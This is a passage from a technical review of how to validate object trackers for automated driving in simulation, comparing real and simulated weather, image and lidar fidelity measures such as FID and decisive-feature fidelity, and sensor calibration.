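The Dutch study of an intersection in Eindhoven, described earlier, has the four scores needed to calculate D for darkness, though only for detection and without matched traffic. In average precision, D is 0.14 for the large detector and 0.16 for the small one, so the simulated night was too hard for both detectors.

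Real recordings of bad weather with tracking labels exist. *Radar-Informed 3D Multi-Object Tracking under Adverse Conditions* (2026) uses TruckScenes, a collection of 747 real driving scenes that includes rain, fog, snow, glare and darkness, and describes its experiments as the first 3D multi-object tracking on that data. The scenes are also demanding because half of the labelled objects are more than 75 metres away, and 40% move faster than 20 metres per second, so they travel more than 10 metres between labelled frames. The difference between average scores in clear weather and in fog would therefore mix the effect of fog with differences in distance and speed, unless the developer compares similar objects.

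### Measuring how much rain a test contains

Even in physical tests, rain intensity can differ from the labelled setting. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, studied a test lane where overhead nozzles spray water into the sensors' field of view. They cite measurements from a German facility where nominal settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres per hour produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. Their own facility has settings from drizzle to heavy rain, and they used "drizzle" for the experiment. They measured the rain at 45 points in an area 2.4 by 7.2 metres, and the average along different straight paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 millimetres per hour.

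The amount of water isn't the only thing that matters. In natural rain, larger drops fall faster, but the nozzles also produced many small, slow drops. The researchers therefore estimate an *equivalent rainfall* for each path:

1. At each point, they record how many drops there are of each size and speed.
2. They compare this pattern with real rain of about the same intensity, using more than 10,000 one-minute samples collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China. The result is a realism score w, which is higher when the drops look more like real rain.
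3. They average the intensities R along the path, giving more weight to realistic points: equivalent rainfall = Σ wR / Σ w.

Suppose one point on a path has rainfall of 10 millimetres per hour and a realism score of 0.6, and another has 20 millimetres per hour and a score of 0.2. The plain average is 15 millimetres per hour, but the equivalent rainfall, which weights each point by its realism score, is (6 + 4) / 0.8 = 12.5.

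The researchers also attach an uncertainty band to each path's equivalent rainfall, and widen it if the drops are unrealistic or if a lidar responds differently than in real rain. To check the lidar, they placed a dummy 20 metres away from it and compared the number and brightness of the points on the dummy with recordings of the same set-up in real rain. The path with the most realistic drops scored 0.69 for realism, but the lidar recorded far more points on the dummy than it does in comparable real rain, so the band more than doubled, from 0.38 to 0.87 millimetres per hour. The researchers preferred two other paths, with equivalent rainfalls of 11.54 ± 0.31 and 8.28 ± 0.34 millimetres per hour, although their realism scores were only 0.43 and 0.46.

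The experiment covers one setting at one facility, with a stationary target and no tracker. A developer could use the same approach for rendered rain, by finding which real rainfall has the same effect on the sensor as the simulator's "heavy rain". Xia and colleagues also describe an earlier lidar test in which the number of points on the target fell as the rain increased, then partly recovered at 120 millimetres per hour. The earlier researchers attributed the recovery to changes in the nozzles and the drops they made, so anyone relying on the labelled rainfall rates alone would have wrongly concluded that extremely heavy rain improves visibility.

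### Real and simulated weather in S2R-Bench

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R-Bench*, compared real bad weather with software imitations of it. They recorded snow, fog, glare and other disturbances on about 700 kilometres of roads in Beijing, and used four existing tools to add similar disturbances to clear recordings. The tests cover detection, not tracking. With detectors trained only on clear data, the scores for finding cars in fog, out of 100, were:

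| | Real fog | Simulated fog |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 7.9 | 22.7 to 38.8, depending on the tool |
| Lidar | 37.6 | 24.4 |

Going by the scores, the simulated fog appears much too easy for the camera and too hard for the lidar. Wang and colleagues judge the tools in a similar way, counting a simulated score as good if it is within 30% of the real one. But D can't be calculated, because the real and simulated clips show different scenes and they don't report scores for the clear test clips.

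Repeated values in the results suggest some of the missing scores. The camera detector scores exactly 38.8 under every condition with one tool, and under simulated sensor misalignment with all four. The simulated misalignment moves only the lidar points, so 38.8 is almost certainly the score on unaltered images. The three tools that changed the images therefore lowered the score by 8 to 16 points.

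The lidar score of 33.2 recurs across simulated snow, glare and tunnels, so it may also be the score on unaltered data. If so, the detector did better in real fog than on the clear clips, and better still in real snow, where it scored 54 to 58. Real snow is unlikely to improve lidar detection, so the snowy scenes were probably easier to begin with. The choice of scenes could therefore entirely explain why simulated fog appears too hard for lidar.

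The same detector design gave a different result for the camera after training on real bad weather. It scored 21.5 in real fog and 18.9 to 20.0 in fog simulated by the three tools that alter images. The scores now agree within 3 points, although the simulated fog hadn't changed. A developer who retrains a detector should therefore check the simulated conditions again, because the earlier check covered only the old detector.

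### SHIFT and its real counterpart

The largest of these condition tests uses SHIFT, the synthetic driving dataset mentioned earlier. Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) generated its 4,850 sequences, which contain about 2.5 million labelled frames, in CARLA. They varied cloud, rain, fog, time of day, the camera's orientation and the number of vehicles and pedestrians.

In 4,250 of the sequences, the conditions stay fixed and every combination of them is equally common. Each sequence starts from a random traffic situation, unlike in Virtual KITTI, where a foggy sequence is a copy of a clear one. Comparing conditions therefore relies on differences in traffic averaging out over many sequences. In the other 600 sequences, the conditions change gradually, for instance from day to night and back.

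The researchers trained a tracker called QDTrack, and separately a detector, on clear daytime scenes only. Both scores in the table are percentages.

| | Clear day | Partly cloudy | Overcast | Dawn or dusk | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker (MOTA) | 56.2 | 53.4 | 46.2 | 44.7 | 41.9 | 25.0 | 16.5 |
| Detector (mean AP) | 46.9 | 47.4 | 41.1 | 37.3 | 41.3 | 21.0 | 15.4 |

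Sun and colleagues then looked for the same trends in BDD100K, the large set of real driving videos. They compared three detectors and three segmentation models, which label every pixel with a category such as road or car. The ranking of the methods and their relative losses in performance were compatible in the two datasets, and they concluded that findings from SHIFT transfer to the real world.

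That conclusion goes further than the evidence for a tracking test, because the comparison didn't include trackers. The researchers also trained separate models on the simulated and real data, so they compared trends between two experiments rather than testing one fixed system on both kinds of data.

Their own results on confidence show that an average can hide a mismatch. They measured calibration error, which is low when a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration matters for trackers because they usually discard boxes below a confidence threshold. The table shows the error, in percent, for three ways of estimating a segmentation model's confidence.

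| | SHIFT, clear | SHIFT, rain | BDD100K, clear | BDD100K, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 3.3 | 64.3 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.2 | 10.0 | 12.3 | 11.4 |
| Ensemble of models | 1.4 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 11.8 |

Simulated rain makes the calibration of the standard output much worse, while real rain slightly improves it. The three methods also rank in opposite orders in simulated and real rain, so a developer who used the simulated results to choose a method for rainy conditions would have picked the one with the largest error in real rain. Averaged over all the changed conditions, the ranking is the same in both datasets, as Sun and colleagues report, but the averages on real data are only 0.9 points apart.

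### Finding out which part of the tracker fails

A drop in the overall score doesn't show whether the detector missed the objects or the tracker linked them wrongly. In fog, the cause is usually the detector. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) tested two trackers, ByteTrack and BoT-SORT, on videos of drones. Their scores stayed high while the detector could still find the drone, then fell sharply once it began to miss. Detectors trained only on clear images did worst in heavy fog, and better detector training helped more than the choice of tracker. This agrees with the Virtual KITTI results, but both studies used synthetic fog, so they could share an error.

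A lidar tracker that follows a single object starts with a sample of the object's shape, called a template, and searches for that shape in later frames. Bad weather can damage either the template or the later view. *Robust Single Object Tracking in LiDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025) measures the two separately in synthetic weather. For each, it calculates the Hausdorff distance between the clean and damaged point clouds, which is the farthest that any point in one cloud lies from its nearest neighbour in the other. It then relates this damage, and the object's distance from the sensor, to the loss of overlap. A developer can use this to decide whether to improve how the tracker starts or how it searches.

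Unusual movement and crowding mainly test association. When Segu and colleagues moved a tracker from pedestrians to dancers, it lost most of its ability to maintain identities but kept most of its detection accuracy. A developer can test movement alone by replaying a simulated street with the same people, clothes and light, and changing only how often pedestrians stop behind a van.

Crowding is harder to isolate because extra pedestrians hide the original ones, but also add ground-truth boxes to the score and may force others to walk around them. The developer can keep the original pedestrians on their old paths, route the new ones around them and score only the originals. Any drop in the score then comes from the crowd's effect on how well the original pedestrians are tracked.

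Fast camera movement can affect both detecting objects and linking them into tracks. *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions* (2026) introduces DynUAV, a set of drone videos with violent changes of viewpoint, and finds that trackers score far worse on it than on MOT17. The paper attributes the fall in IDF1 to frequent identity switches and broken tracks. MOTA also fell sharply, and since identity switches have little influence on MOTA, the trackers must also have missed many objects or reported false ones. The two datasets differ in much more than camera movement, so replaying one simulated scene with a steady camera and then a shaking one would give cleaner evidence of its effect.

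Bypassing the detector is another way to separate the two parts. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) gives trackers the true boxes after damaging them in controlled ways. It removes runs of consecutive boxes and shifts or resizes others, with some errors that persist and some that change every frame. At the middle of three severity levels, a gap has a 1% chance of starting in any frame for each object. Every tracker receives equally damaged input, so differences in score come from how the trackers predict and link boxes.

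This could also reduce the need for realistic fog images. A developer could measure how long a detector loses objects in real fog, then remove boxes from simulated traffic in the same pattern. The result would depend on enough data from real fog to learn the pattern, including whether nearby objects tend to disappear together.

### Choosing the conditions

The choice of test conditions should start from the system's operating conditions. Xia and colleagues note that two international standards, ISO 34502 and ISO 34503, require tests of automated driving to specify the road, traffic and environment, with weather and visibility among the main elements. For each element, the developer needs a range in measurable units, such as visibility down to 80 metres, because "fog" alone is too vague.

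Testing each condition separately misses the effects of combinations. At the Eindhoven intersection, rain and darkness harmed tracking far more together than separately, and the simulator did not reproduce this effect. The developer should therefore calculate D for important combinations too.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Five kinds of weather, four times of day, three traffic densities, three camera angles and three speeds make 540. A common compromise in software testing is to cover every pair of values at least once. Here that takes at least 20 scenes, since there are 20 pairs of weather and time of day, and a good design needs few more. These scenes may still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a low sun, a wet road and a crowd.

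SHIFT's even spread of conditions is good for finding weaknesses, but an unweighted average doesn't predict the score a tracker will get in use. QDTrack's seven scores average 40.6. They average 53.0 when weighted for a hypothetical delivery fleet that drives only by day, with 60% clear weather, 20% partly cloudy, 10% overcast, 9% rain and 1% fog. The developer should report the score for each condition so that others can apply their own weights.

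Some failures happen only while conditions are changing. A car may be following another out of a dark tunnel when its camera image suddenly turns white, and a test made up of separate dark and bright clips doesn't include that moment. Sun and colleagues used their gradually changing sequences to study segmentation models that adapt during driving, but similar sequences can also test whether a tracker keeps the same identity for each object through the change.

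A developer can also search for failures instead of testing a fixed list. If a tracker passes with a visibility of 200 metres and fails at 50, the developer can test the midpoint and repeat with whichever half contains the change. Five steps locate the limit to within about 5 metres. This assumes that performance falls steadily as the fog thickens, which may not hold in simulation, as shown by the lidar test in which visibility recovered at the heaviest rain setting. When there are more conditions to vary, a search program can change several at once and keep moving towards settings where the tracker scores lower.

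Such a search looks for the worst cases, so its failure rate doesn't show how often the tracker would fail in ordinary driving. It also tends to find faults in the simulator, because a badly drawn pedestrian in thick fog lowers the score just as a real weakness in the tracker does. The developer has to re-stage a sample of the failures with real sensors before treating them as faults in the tracker.

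## Comparing the sensor data and the evidence the model uses

A tracker can get the same score on a real video and its synthetic copy without behaving the same way on both. Errors can cancel out in the score, as misses and false alarms did on Virtual KITTI's city street. A model can also give the same output for different reasons. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driving model that steers 20 degrees left in both versions of a scene. A pedestrian triggers the turn in the real image, but in the synthetic image the trigger is a road sign next to a dog, which the model also misidentifies.

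This matters because developers want to use the simulator for scenes they haven't filmed. If they remove the sign from the synthetic scene, the steering will change, although removing it from the real street would make no difference. To catch such problems, they have to compare the real and synthetic sensor data, and the parts of each that determine the model's output.

### Distances between sets of images

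The most common measure of how closely synthetic images resemble real ones is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). The developer passes both sets of images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, which turns each image into a list of numbers called features. FID then compares the average and the spread of the features in the two sets:

FID = |μᵣ − μₛ|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σₛ − 2(ΣᵣΣₛ)^½)

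Here μᵣ and μₛ are the average features of the real and synthetic images. The matrices Σᵣ and Σₛ record how much each feature varies and which features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2 on real images, and 6 with a standard deviation of 1 on synthetic ones, FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

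The formula treats the features as if they followed a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). Its result also depends on the number of images, so *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026) uses real and synthetic sets of equal size.

The kernel inception distance (KID) uses the same network but doesn't assume a bell curve. *When Digital Twins Meet Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a maximum mean discrepancy, which compares images in pairs:

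MMD² = average k(real, real) + average k(synthetic, synthetic) − 2 × average k(real, synthetic)

The function k, called a kernel, gives a higher value when two images have more similar features. If it averages 0.8 for pairs of real images, 0.9 for pairs of synthetic images and 0.6 for pairs with one of each, the result is 0.8 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.5. If the two sets are statistically alike, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero.

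Neither distance has a natural scale. *Effects of Sim2Real Image Translation on Lane Keeping Assist System* (2022) tested a network that restyles CARLA images to look like real roads, and calculated FID with feature lists of four different lengths. Restyling reduced the distance to real images by 84% with one length (from 7.34 to 1.20) but by only 25% with another (from 321.97 to 240.80). A developer should therefore keep the features fixed and also measure the distance between two sets of real images to see how low a good score can be.

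Both distances also describe whole images, while a tracker depends on small parts of them. A pedestrian measuring 40 by 120 pixels fills about 1% of a KITTI frame, so she could disappear with little effect on FID. *Cam2Sim* reports that FID fell from 245.9 to 37.7 when Gaussian splatting replaced CARLA's standard rendering. But the tool reconstructs only the surroundings, so this improvement isn't evidence that the cars and people a tracker has to follow look more realistic.

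FID also ignores the order of the frames, so shuffling a video would leave its FID unchanged but make tracking impossible. The Fréchet video distance, which *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) uses alongside FID, compares features of video clips and so accounts for consistency over time. However, it still measures the whole image rather than individual pedestrians.

### Whether image distances predict performance

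The evidence on this is mixed. Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, used a neural network to reconstruct scenes from nuScenes, a set of real driving recordings. They ran three 3D object detectors and a model that maps lanes on both the real and the reconstructed images. FID and LPIPS were both strong indicators of how much performance fell. LPIPS compares the network features of two matching images patch by patch.

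The same experiment shows why an image distance can't replace a test of the model. All three detectors received the same reconstructed images, so the image distance was the same for each. Yet FCOS3D lost more than half of its mean average precision, while BEVFormer lost much less. FID may also have worked well here because every image came from one reconstruction method, in daylight and without heavy rain. Under those conditions, more blur usually means worse detection. Images from a game engine and a video generator have different faults, and the set with the lower FID might still be worse for a particular detector.

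A model's outputs may differ even when the simulated and real images closely match. Safaei and colleagues point out that a change too small to affect a pixel measure can greatly alter a fragile model's output.

### Lidar measurements of a single target

Comparing the measurements on each object keeps the background from dominating the result. *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues, 2023) did this with driverless race cars in Las Vegas. The researchers recorded the cars with lidar and GPS, then replayed the same laps in a Unity simulation with a model of the same lidar. This gave them 6,000 real and 6,000 simulated scans with the cars in the same positions.

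They trained a lidar detector called PointRCNN on each set. The table gives its average precision in percent, requiring a 70% overlap.

| Training data | Tested on real scans | Tested on simulated scans |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 52.0 | 62.5 |
| Simulated | 38.2 | 96.8 |

Huch and colleagues focus on the 14-point loss from training on simulated scans. The first row is more relevant to validation because it shows the same trained detector tested in simulation and in the real world. Its precision is more than 10 points higher in simulation than in the real world, even though the traffic is identical.

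The lidar points on each car help explain the difference. A real car returned 219 points on average, about 13% fewer than the 251 from a simulated one. When the researchers combined the points from many scans into one picture of the car, noise obscured the real car's shape beyond 67 metres, while the simulated car kept its shape. The real wheels returned few points, because tyres are dark and the laser often hits them at a shallow angle.

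Distance reduced detection accuracy much more in reality than in simulation. For the detector trained and tested on real scans, average precision fell from 90.4% within 33 metres to 16.3% beyond 67 metres. For the one trained and tested in simulation, it fell only from 99.9% to 89.5%. A tracker tested on the simulated cars would pick up distant vehicles earlier than it would in reality and estimate their speed from steadier bounding boxes.

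The researchers then tried two simple changes to the simulated lidar. Training on scans with 2 centimetres of random noise added along each beam raised average precision on real scans from 38.2% to 41.6%. Deleting 20% of the points at random lowered it slightly, even though this would have brought the average car to about 201 points, closer to the real figure. Matching the number of points probably didn't help because real scans lose points mainly on particular surfaces and at long range, rather than at random.

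Standard distances between point clouds gave conflicting results on these changes. The Chamfer distance is based on how far each point lies from the nearest point in the other cloud, and the earth mover's distance on how far points have to move to turn one cloud into the other. By the earth mover's distance, noise made the simulation more realistic and deletion made it less realistic, which agrees with the detector results. But the distance changed by less than 0.1%, so the agreement is weak evidence. The Chamfer distance improved most with deletion, which the researchers attributed to its sensitivity to outlying points, which deletion had thinned out.

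The study covers one model of car on one track. Its GPS and lidar weren't synchronised, so some bounding boxes in the real data are slightly off the car. This may partly explain the detector's lower precision on real scans.

### Judging a simulated camera by a detector's response

A camera simulation can differ from reality in many ways that don't affect a detector. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, therefore compare how a detector responds to similar objects in real and simulated images. Their method doesn't need matched pairs:

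1. Take a patch of the image around one labelled object. The patch, with any neighbouring objects in it, is the object's context.
2. Find similar contexts in both sets of images. Similarity is the number of pixels labelled in both patches divided by the number labelled in either. If each patch has 1,000 labelled pixels and 900 coincide, the similarity is 900 / 1,100 = 0.82, which passes the researchers' limit of 0.8.
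3. Measure how well the detector's box overlaps the true box for every object in the two groups.
4. Compare the two groups of overlaps, then repeat for the other objects and average the results.

The fourth step uses the 1-Wasserstein distance. For two equally long lists, it is calculated by sorting both and averaging the absolute differences between corresponding values. Suppose the overlaps are 0.6 and 1.0 on real images and 0.8 and 0.8 on simulated ones. Both lists average 0.8, but the distance is 0.2 because opposite differences don't cancel.

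The method also gives an overlap fraction, the share of real contexts with at least one similar simulated context. If only 10% have one, a small distance provides little information about the other 90%.

Elmquist and colleagues tested the method with small red and green cones that marked a course for a one-sixth-scale car. They photographed the cones in a laboratory and a hallway and built virtual copies of both places. In the laboratory, a detector trained on real images responded almost identically to real and simulated cones, but one trained on simulated images responded very differently to the two. The simulated camera was therefore good enough for testing only the first detector.

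Coverage was limited even in the laboratory, where the simulated camera followed the real car's recorded path. When the researchers split the images into smaller sets, only about half of the real contexts had a simulated counterpart, versus about 60% when they compared real images with other real images. The examples left out of the hallway comparison tended to be more complicated. In a tracking test, the more complicated examples would be crowded scenes, so the developer should report the overlap fraction for crowds separately.

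Matched pairs also allow the object-by-object comparison described earlier. In *Instance Performance Difference*, Chen and Negrut (2024) matched each rock in photographs of a mock lunar landscape to the same rock in a synthetic image, and averaged the absolute difference in the detector's overlap. They used this average to choose between two models of how light reflects off the ground. For a detector trained on the photographs, the average difference was 0.23 with one model and 0.32 with the other. The first model is closer to reality, but 0.23 is still a large difference on a scale from 0 to 1.

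Some of that error may come from imperfect alignment. Elmquist and colleagues compared simulated image sets that differed only by random errors of about 1 centimetre in camera position and 1 degree in camera angle. The detector's overlap on individual cones changed noticeably, but the distribution of overlaps changed less. A developer should run the same check before interpreting an object-by-object comparison, to see how much disagreement to expect from misalignment alone.

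Lindström and colleagues check whether a detector makes the same mistakes on real and rendered images of the same scene. They score the detections on rendered images against those on real images as ground truth, then swap the two and average the scores. Agreement fell with distance. Most of the overall loss came from missing or spurious detections, while errors in the size, direction and velocity of correctly detected objects changed less. So rendered scenes like these would probably affect when a track starts or breaks more than how accurately it follows a car.

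### Finding the evidence that decides an output

All these comparisons cover only what the model receives or returns. *A Study on Quantifying Sim2Real Image Gap in Autonomous Driving Simulations* (Park, Pahk and colleagues, 2023) instead compared the attention maps of a lane-finding network on simulated and real roads. An attention map shows where the network's internal activity is strong, but the output may not depend on that activity.

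Decisive-Feature Fidelity (DFF), which Safaei and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests that dependence directly. It finds the smallest change to an image that would shift the model's output, then compares where that change falls in the real image and in its synthetic twin. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, calculate it as follows:

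1. Reduce the model's output to one number, s, such as the steering value or the average probability that a pixel shows drivable road.
2. Set a target 0.1 away from the current value.
3. Adjust the pixels step by step to make this expression as small as possible, where x is the original image and x′ the altered one: (s(x′) − target)² + w × mean|x′ − x| + λ × TV(x′).
4. From the versions that achieve at least 80% of the intended shift, keep the one that differs least from the original.
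5. Record how much each pixel changed. This is the decisive map, M.

The first term in the expression pulls the output towards the target, the second keeps the changes small, and TV (total variation) discourages scattered specks. The weights w and λ set the balance between them. The researchers average each map over a grid of 16 by 16 cells and take the mean squared difference:

DFF = (1/256) × Σ (M_real − M_synthetic)²

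A lower DFF is better, despite the name. Suppose that on a grid of four cells, the real map is 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the synthetic map is 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0.3. Much of the decisive evidence has moved from the first cell to the last, and DFF is (0.09 + 0 + 0 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.045.

A second version of the measure labels each part of the image by type, such as road, sky or pole, and shows which types gained or lost influence. In the 2026 experiments, poles, traffic lights and vegetation had less influence in the synthetic images.

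### How output and evidence compare

The 2026 study used 96 real KITTI images and their matched synthetic scenes from Virtual KITTI 2. Ten image generators, trained in different ways, each produced a synthetic version of every real image. The study then ran three fixed models on the real and generated images, one to predict a steering angle, one to mark the drivable road and one to find lane lines. This gave 2,880 comparisons (96 × 10 × 3).

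If similar outputs meant similar evidence, DFF would fall as output agreement rose, giving a correlation near −1. The rank correlations were much weaker:

| Model | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.22 | +0.10 to +0.34 |
| Drivable road | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.19 to +0.02 |

For steering, closer outputs went with slightly *less* similar evidence. Neither appearance nor distances between the models' internal features predicted evidence similarity any better. The correlation between LPIPS and DFF was between −0.22 and 0.22 for every model. On 60 pairs from two other scenes, the correlations between output agreement and DFF were all close to zero. In those scenes, images that looked more like their targets tended to have more similar evidence only for the drivable-road model (a correlation of −0.41).

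In 426 of the 2,880 comparisons, or 14.8%, the synthetic image ranked high for appearance and output but low for evidence. If the two rankings were unrelated, chance would produce about 13.5%. These cases are useful for an engineer to inspect, but they are defined by rank, so the figure doesn't measure how often a simulated test would give a misleading result.

A weak correlation could also mean that DFF measures mostly noise. To rule this out for the steering model, Safaei and colleagues trained two copies of it on images with a small added patch. One copy learned to steer by the patch's brightness, and the other learned to ignore the patch and use the road. On 60 test images, both copies agreed equally well with the original model's steering. The decisive map of the copy that relied on the patch was concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the chance level, and that copy's DFF from the original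 was 2.1 times the other's. At least in this model, DFF can therefore detect a change in the evidence used that can't be seen in the output. A similar test didn't work for the other two models.

### Limits of the decisive maps

The maps depend on the method used to calculate them. When Safaei and colleagues tried a second, simpler method, the two sets of distances agreed well for drivable road, with a correlation of 0.87, but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). The link between output and evidence was weak with both methods, but the exact DFF of a single image or generator isn't reliable. The researchers recommend using DFF to find cases to review.

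The generated images also matched the real ones rather poorly. The drivable areas that the model marked in the two sets of images overlapped by only 0.45 on average, and the average lane-line agreement score was 0.12 out of 1. The 2025 study used the Virtual KITTI 2 images themselves and also found weak correlations, none stronger than 0.21 in either direction, which gives some reason to doubt that a better simulator would link output and evidence more closely.

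Both studies use the same collection of roads. Any error in matching the pairs raises DFF. For example, a car missing from the synthetic scene can look like a change in the evidence the model uses.

DFF also has no established acceptable limit. The 2025 study set its limits so that 90% or 95% of a reference group of real and synthetic pairs passed. A pair that fails is therefore unusual for that simulator, but one that passes may still be a poor match if all the pairs in the reference group were poor matches.

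The largest gap for this subject is that none of the three models tracks objects, or even detects separate ones. Safaei and colleagues make no claim about behaviour over time.

### What an equivalent check for a tracker would compare

A tracker makes several decisions about each person, so one map per image isn't enough. The developer would have to check detection, association and motion separately, using matched pairs.

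The developer could look for the smallest image change that pushes the detector's confidence in one person below the threshold. For a woman on the real street, this change might fall on her head and legs, while in the simulation it might fall on a hard-edged shadow at her feet. The detector finds her in both, but it might miss the simulated woman on an overcast day, when she would have no shadow. The engine's mask shows exactly how much of the change lies on her body.

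For **association**, the useful quantity is how close the tracker came to choosing the wrong person. Suppose that on the real street, the woman's appearance descriptor after she passes the van is 0.3 away from her earlier one and the nearest other pedestrian's is 0.5 away, a margin of 0.2. If the distances in simulation are 0.1 and 0.6, the margin is 0.5. The tracker keeps her identity both times, but a little blur could cause a switch on the real street and not in simulation.

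The developer can also switch off one cue at a time to see how much the tracker relies on it. Suppose the tracker keeps 85 of 100 identities through an occlusion both on real video and in simulation, but without the appearance descriptor it keeps 50 on real video and 80 in simulation. Despite the equal initial scores, the tracker depends much more on appearance in real video, so a simulated test would understate the harm from anything that makes people look alike, such as darkness or uniforms.

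For **motion**, the developer can measure the distance between each predicted box and the detection that the tracker matches to it. The true paths are the same in a matched pair, so a consistent difference in this distance suggests unsteady detections or a mistake in the simulated copy. If the distance is typically 2 pixels in simulation and 6 on real video, the overlap for a distant pedestrian whose box is 8 pixels wide would be 0.6 in simulation and 0.14 on real video. The developer also needs to compare the Kalman filter's estimates of speed and uncertainty.

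Because a transformer tracker has no separate cues to switch off, the developer could instead search for the smallest change to a short clip that breaks the link between two frames. The pixels that determine the link might be in an earlier frame, so the maps would have to cover the whole clip.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what the developer needs to decide.

| Purpose | Measure | Main weakness |
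|---|---|---|
| Compare versions of one renderer | FID or KID, with a baseline between two real sets | Small objects hardly affect it |
| Check generated video over time | Fréchet video distance, plus each person's appearance descriptor from frame to frame | The video distance can miss a change in one person |
| Correct a lidar model | Number and pattern of points on each target, by distance | A matching average can hide a wrong pattern |
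| Validate a camera without matched pairs | Detector response in similar contexts, with the overlap fraction | Says nothing about contexts without a counterpart |
| Check whether the same objects cause errors | Object-by-object comparison on matched pairs | Sensitive to small alignment errors |
| Find right answers reached for different reasons | Decisive maps and tests with one cue switched off | Maps are noisy, and the published tests include no tracker |

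Image distances take little enough computation to run on every new version of the simulator. The decisive maps are also practical to compute, at about one second per image for each model on a single graphics card, but they need matched pairs and someone to inspect the results. Safaei and colleagues advise treating a mismatch in the maps as a reason to examine the scene or withhold trust in the simulated result, but not treating a match as evidence that the system is safe, because a match removes only one particular doubt.

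## Reducing the gap without spoiling the test

A developer who finds a large gap between simulated and real scores can change the simulator to bring its results closer to real ones, or change the tracker to work better in the real world. Both can shrink the gap, but only a better simulator improves the validation. A changed tracker is a new system under test, so the developer has to measure its gap again.

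Suppose a tracker scores 80 in simulation and 70 on real streets, a gap of 10 points. After retraining, it scores 82 in simulation, so subtracting the old gap gives a predicted real score of 72. The true score might be 78 if the retraining mainly taught the tracker to cope with real images, or 68 if it taught the tracker the simulator's quirks. If the developer had instead improved the simulator until the original tracker scored 71 there, the real score would still be 70, but the simulated score would now be a good guide to it.

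Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies and found that 76% were aimed at reducing the gap. They caution that reducing one discrepancy, or adding real content to a simulation, doesn't by itself show that simulated and physical tests would lead to the same conclusion.

### Calibrating the sensor model

Calibration means adjusting a simulator's parameters until it reproduces real measurements. *Physical AI* (2026) writes this as a problem of Bayesian inference:

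p(ξ | data) ∝ p(data | ξ) × p(ξ)

Here ξ stands for the simulator's parameters. The last term, the prior, holds what the developer knows beforehand, such as datasheet values and physical limits. The term before it measures how well a simulator with those parameters reproduces the recordings. A value that fits the recordings but contradicts the datasheet therefore gets a low probability.

Camera noise is a simple example. In a common model, the variance of the noise rises linearly with brightness: variance = a × brightness + b. A developer photographs two grey cards and measures a variance of 6 at brightness 50 and 18 at brightness 200, which gives a = 0.08 and b = 2. The model then predicts a variance of 11.6 at brightness 120, which the developer can test with a third card. If the measured variance is 16, no choice of a and b fits all three cards, and the simulator needs another source of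 noise.

*Physical AI* makes the same point about robots, saying that no parameter value can fix a model that leaves out twisting cables or a soft gripper pad. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists effects that simulators often omit or idealise, including lens behaviour, delays in sensor readings and GPS errors from reflected signals. A delay in one sensor matters to a tracker that combines camera and lidar because it shifts moving objects in that sensor's data but not in the other's.

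Calibration can also produce a range of values instead of a single best one. *Physical AI* describes a method called SimOpt that does this. A range suits a fleet whose cameras differ slightly. The developer can run the test with several values from the range and report how much the score varies.

A few real measurements can narrow the gap considerably. *VisionSIM* (2026) presents a simulator that calibrates one of its depth sensors on a handful of real readings. For another depth camera, which infers distance from a shift in the phase of reflected light, the simulated phase differed from the real one by 0.13 radians on average. If a full cycle of 6.28 radians covers 7.5 metres, the error is about 16 centimetres. Some of the remaining errors come from parameters that nobody measured on the real device. The simulated event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of full frames,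 uses a generic value for the pause after each event, which may affect how many events it produces.

These figures compare sensor readings, but a tracker may be sensitive to other aspects of the image. Chen and Negrut's lunar experiment, described earlier, shows how to check a calibration on a perception task. They compared two models of reflected light using a detector's results on individual rocks.

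The developer should set each simulator parameter from a measurement of the thing it describes, and use the tracker's score only as a check. If the developer instead adjusts the parameters until the tracker's simulated score matches its real-world score, errors can cancel out. For example, if the simulated night is too dark and the simulated headlights are too bright, the average score may be right even though the simulator makes parked cars too hard to find and moving cars too easy.

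### Translating rendered images

An image-translation network redraws a rendered frame in the style of real photographs. The labels still come from the original scene, so the network mustn't move or erase any object.

Style transfer may narrow the gap only slightly. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), applying it to simulated images of car interiors reduced their Fréchet inception distance to real images from 159.5 to 151.9, or about 5%. The study also suggests that objects whose appearance makes them undetectable in reality may become undetectable after the transformation. This could make the images more realistic, or it could mean that the network has erased something a real camera would show, and a matched real image is needed to tell which.

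Translation can change what is in a scene even when the result looks convincing. *Sim2Real Diffusion* (2025) tested a diffusion model in the opposite direction, turning real images into simulated-looking ones. The model added lane markings to a road, smoothed away creases and reflections, turned a pavement into a dirt track and replaced real trees with simulated ones. The paper counts this as successful adaptation because each scene kept its layout. In a tracking test, smoothing away a reflection could remove a false alarm that the tracker would have raised on a real street.

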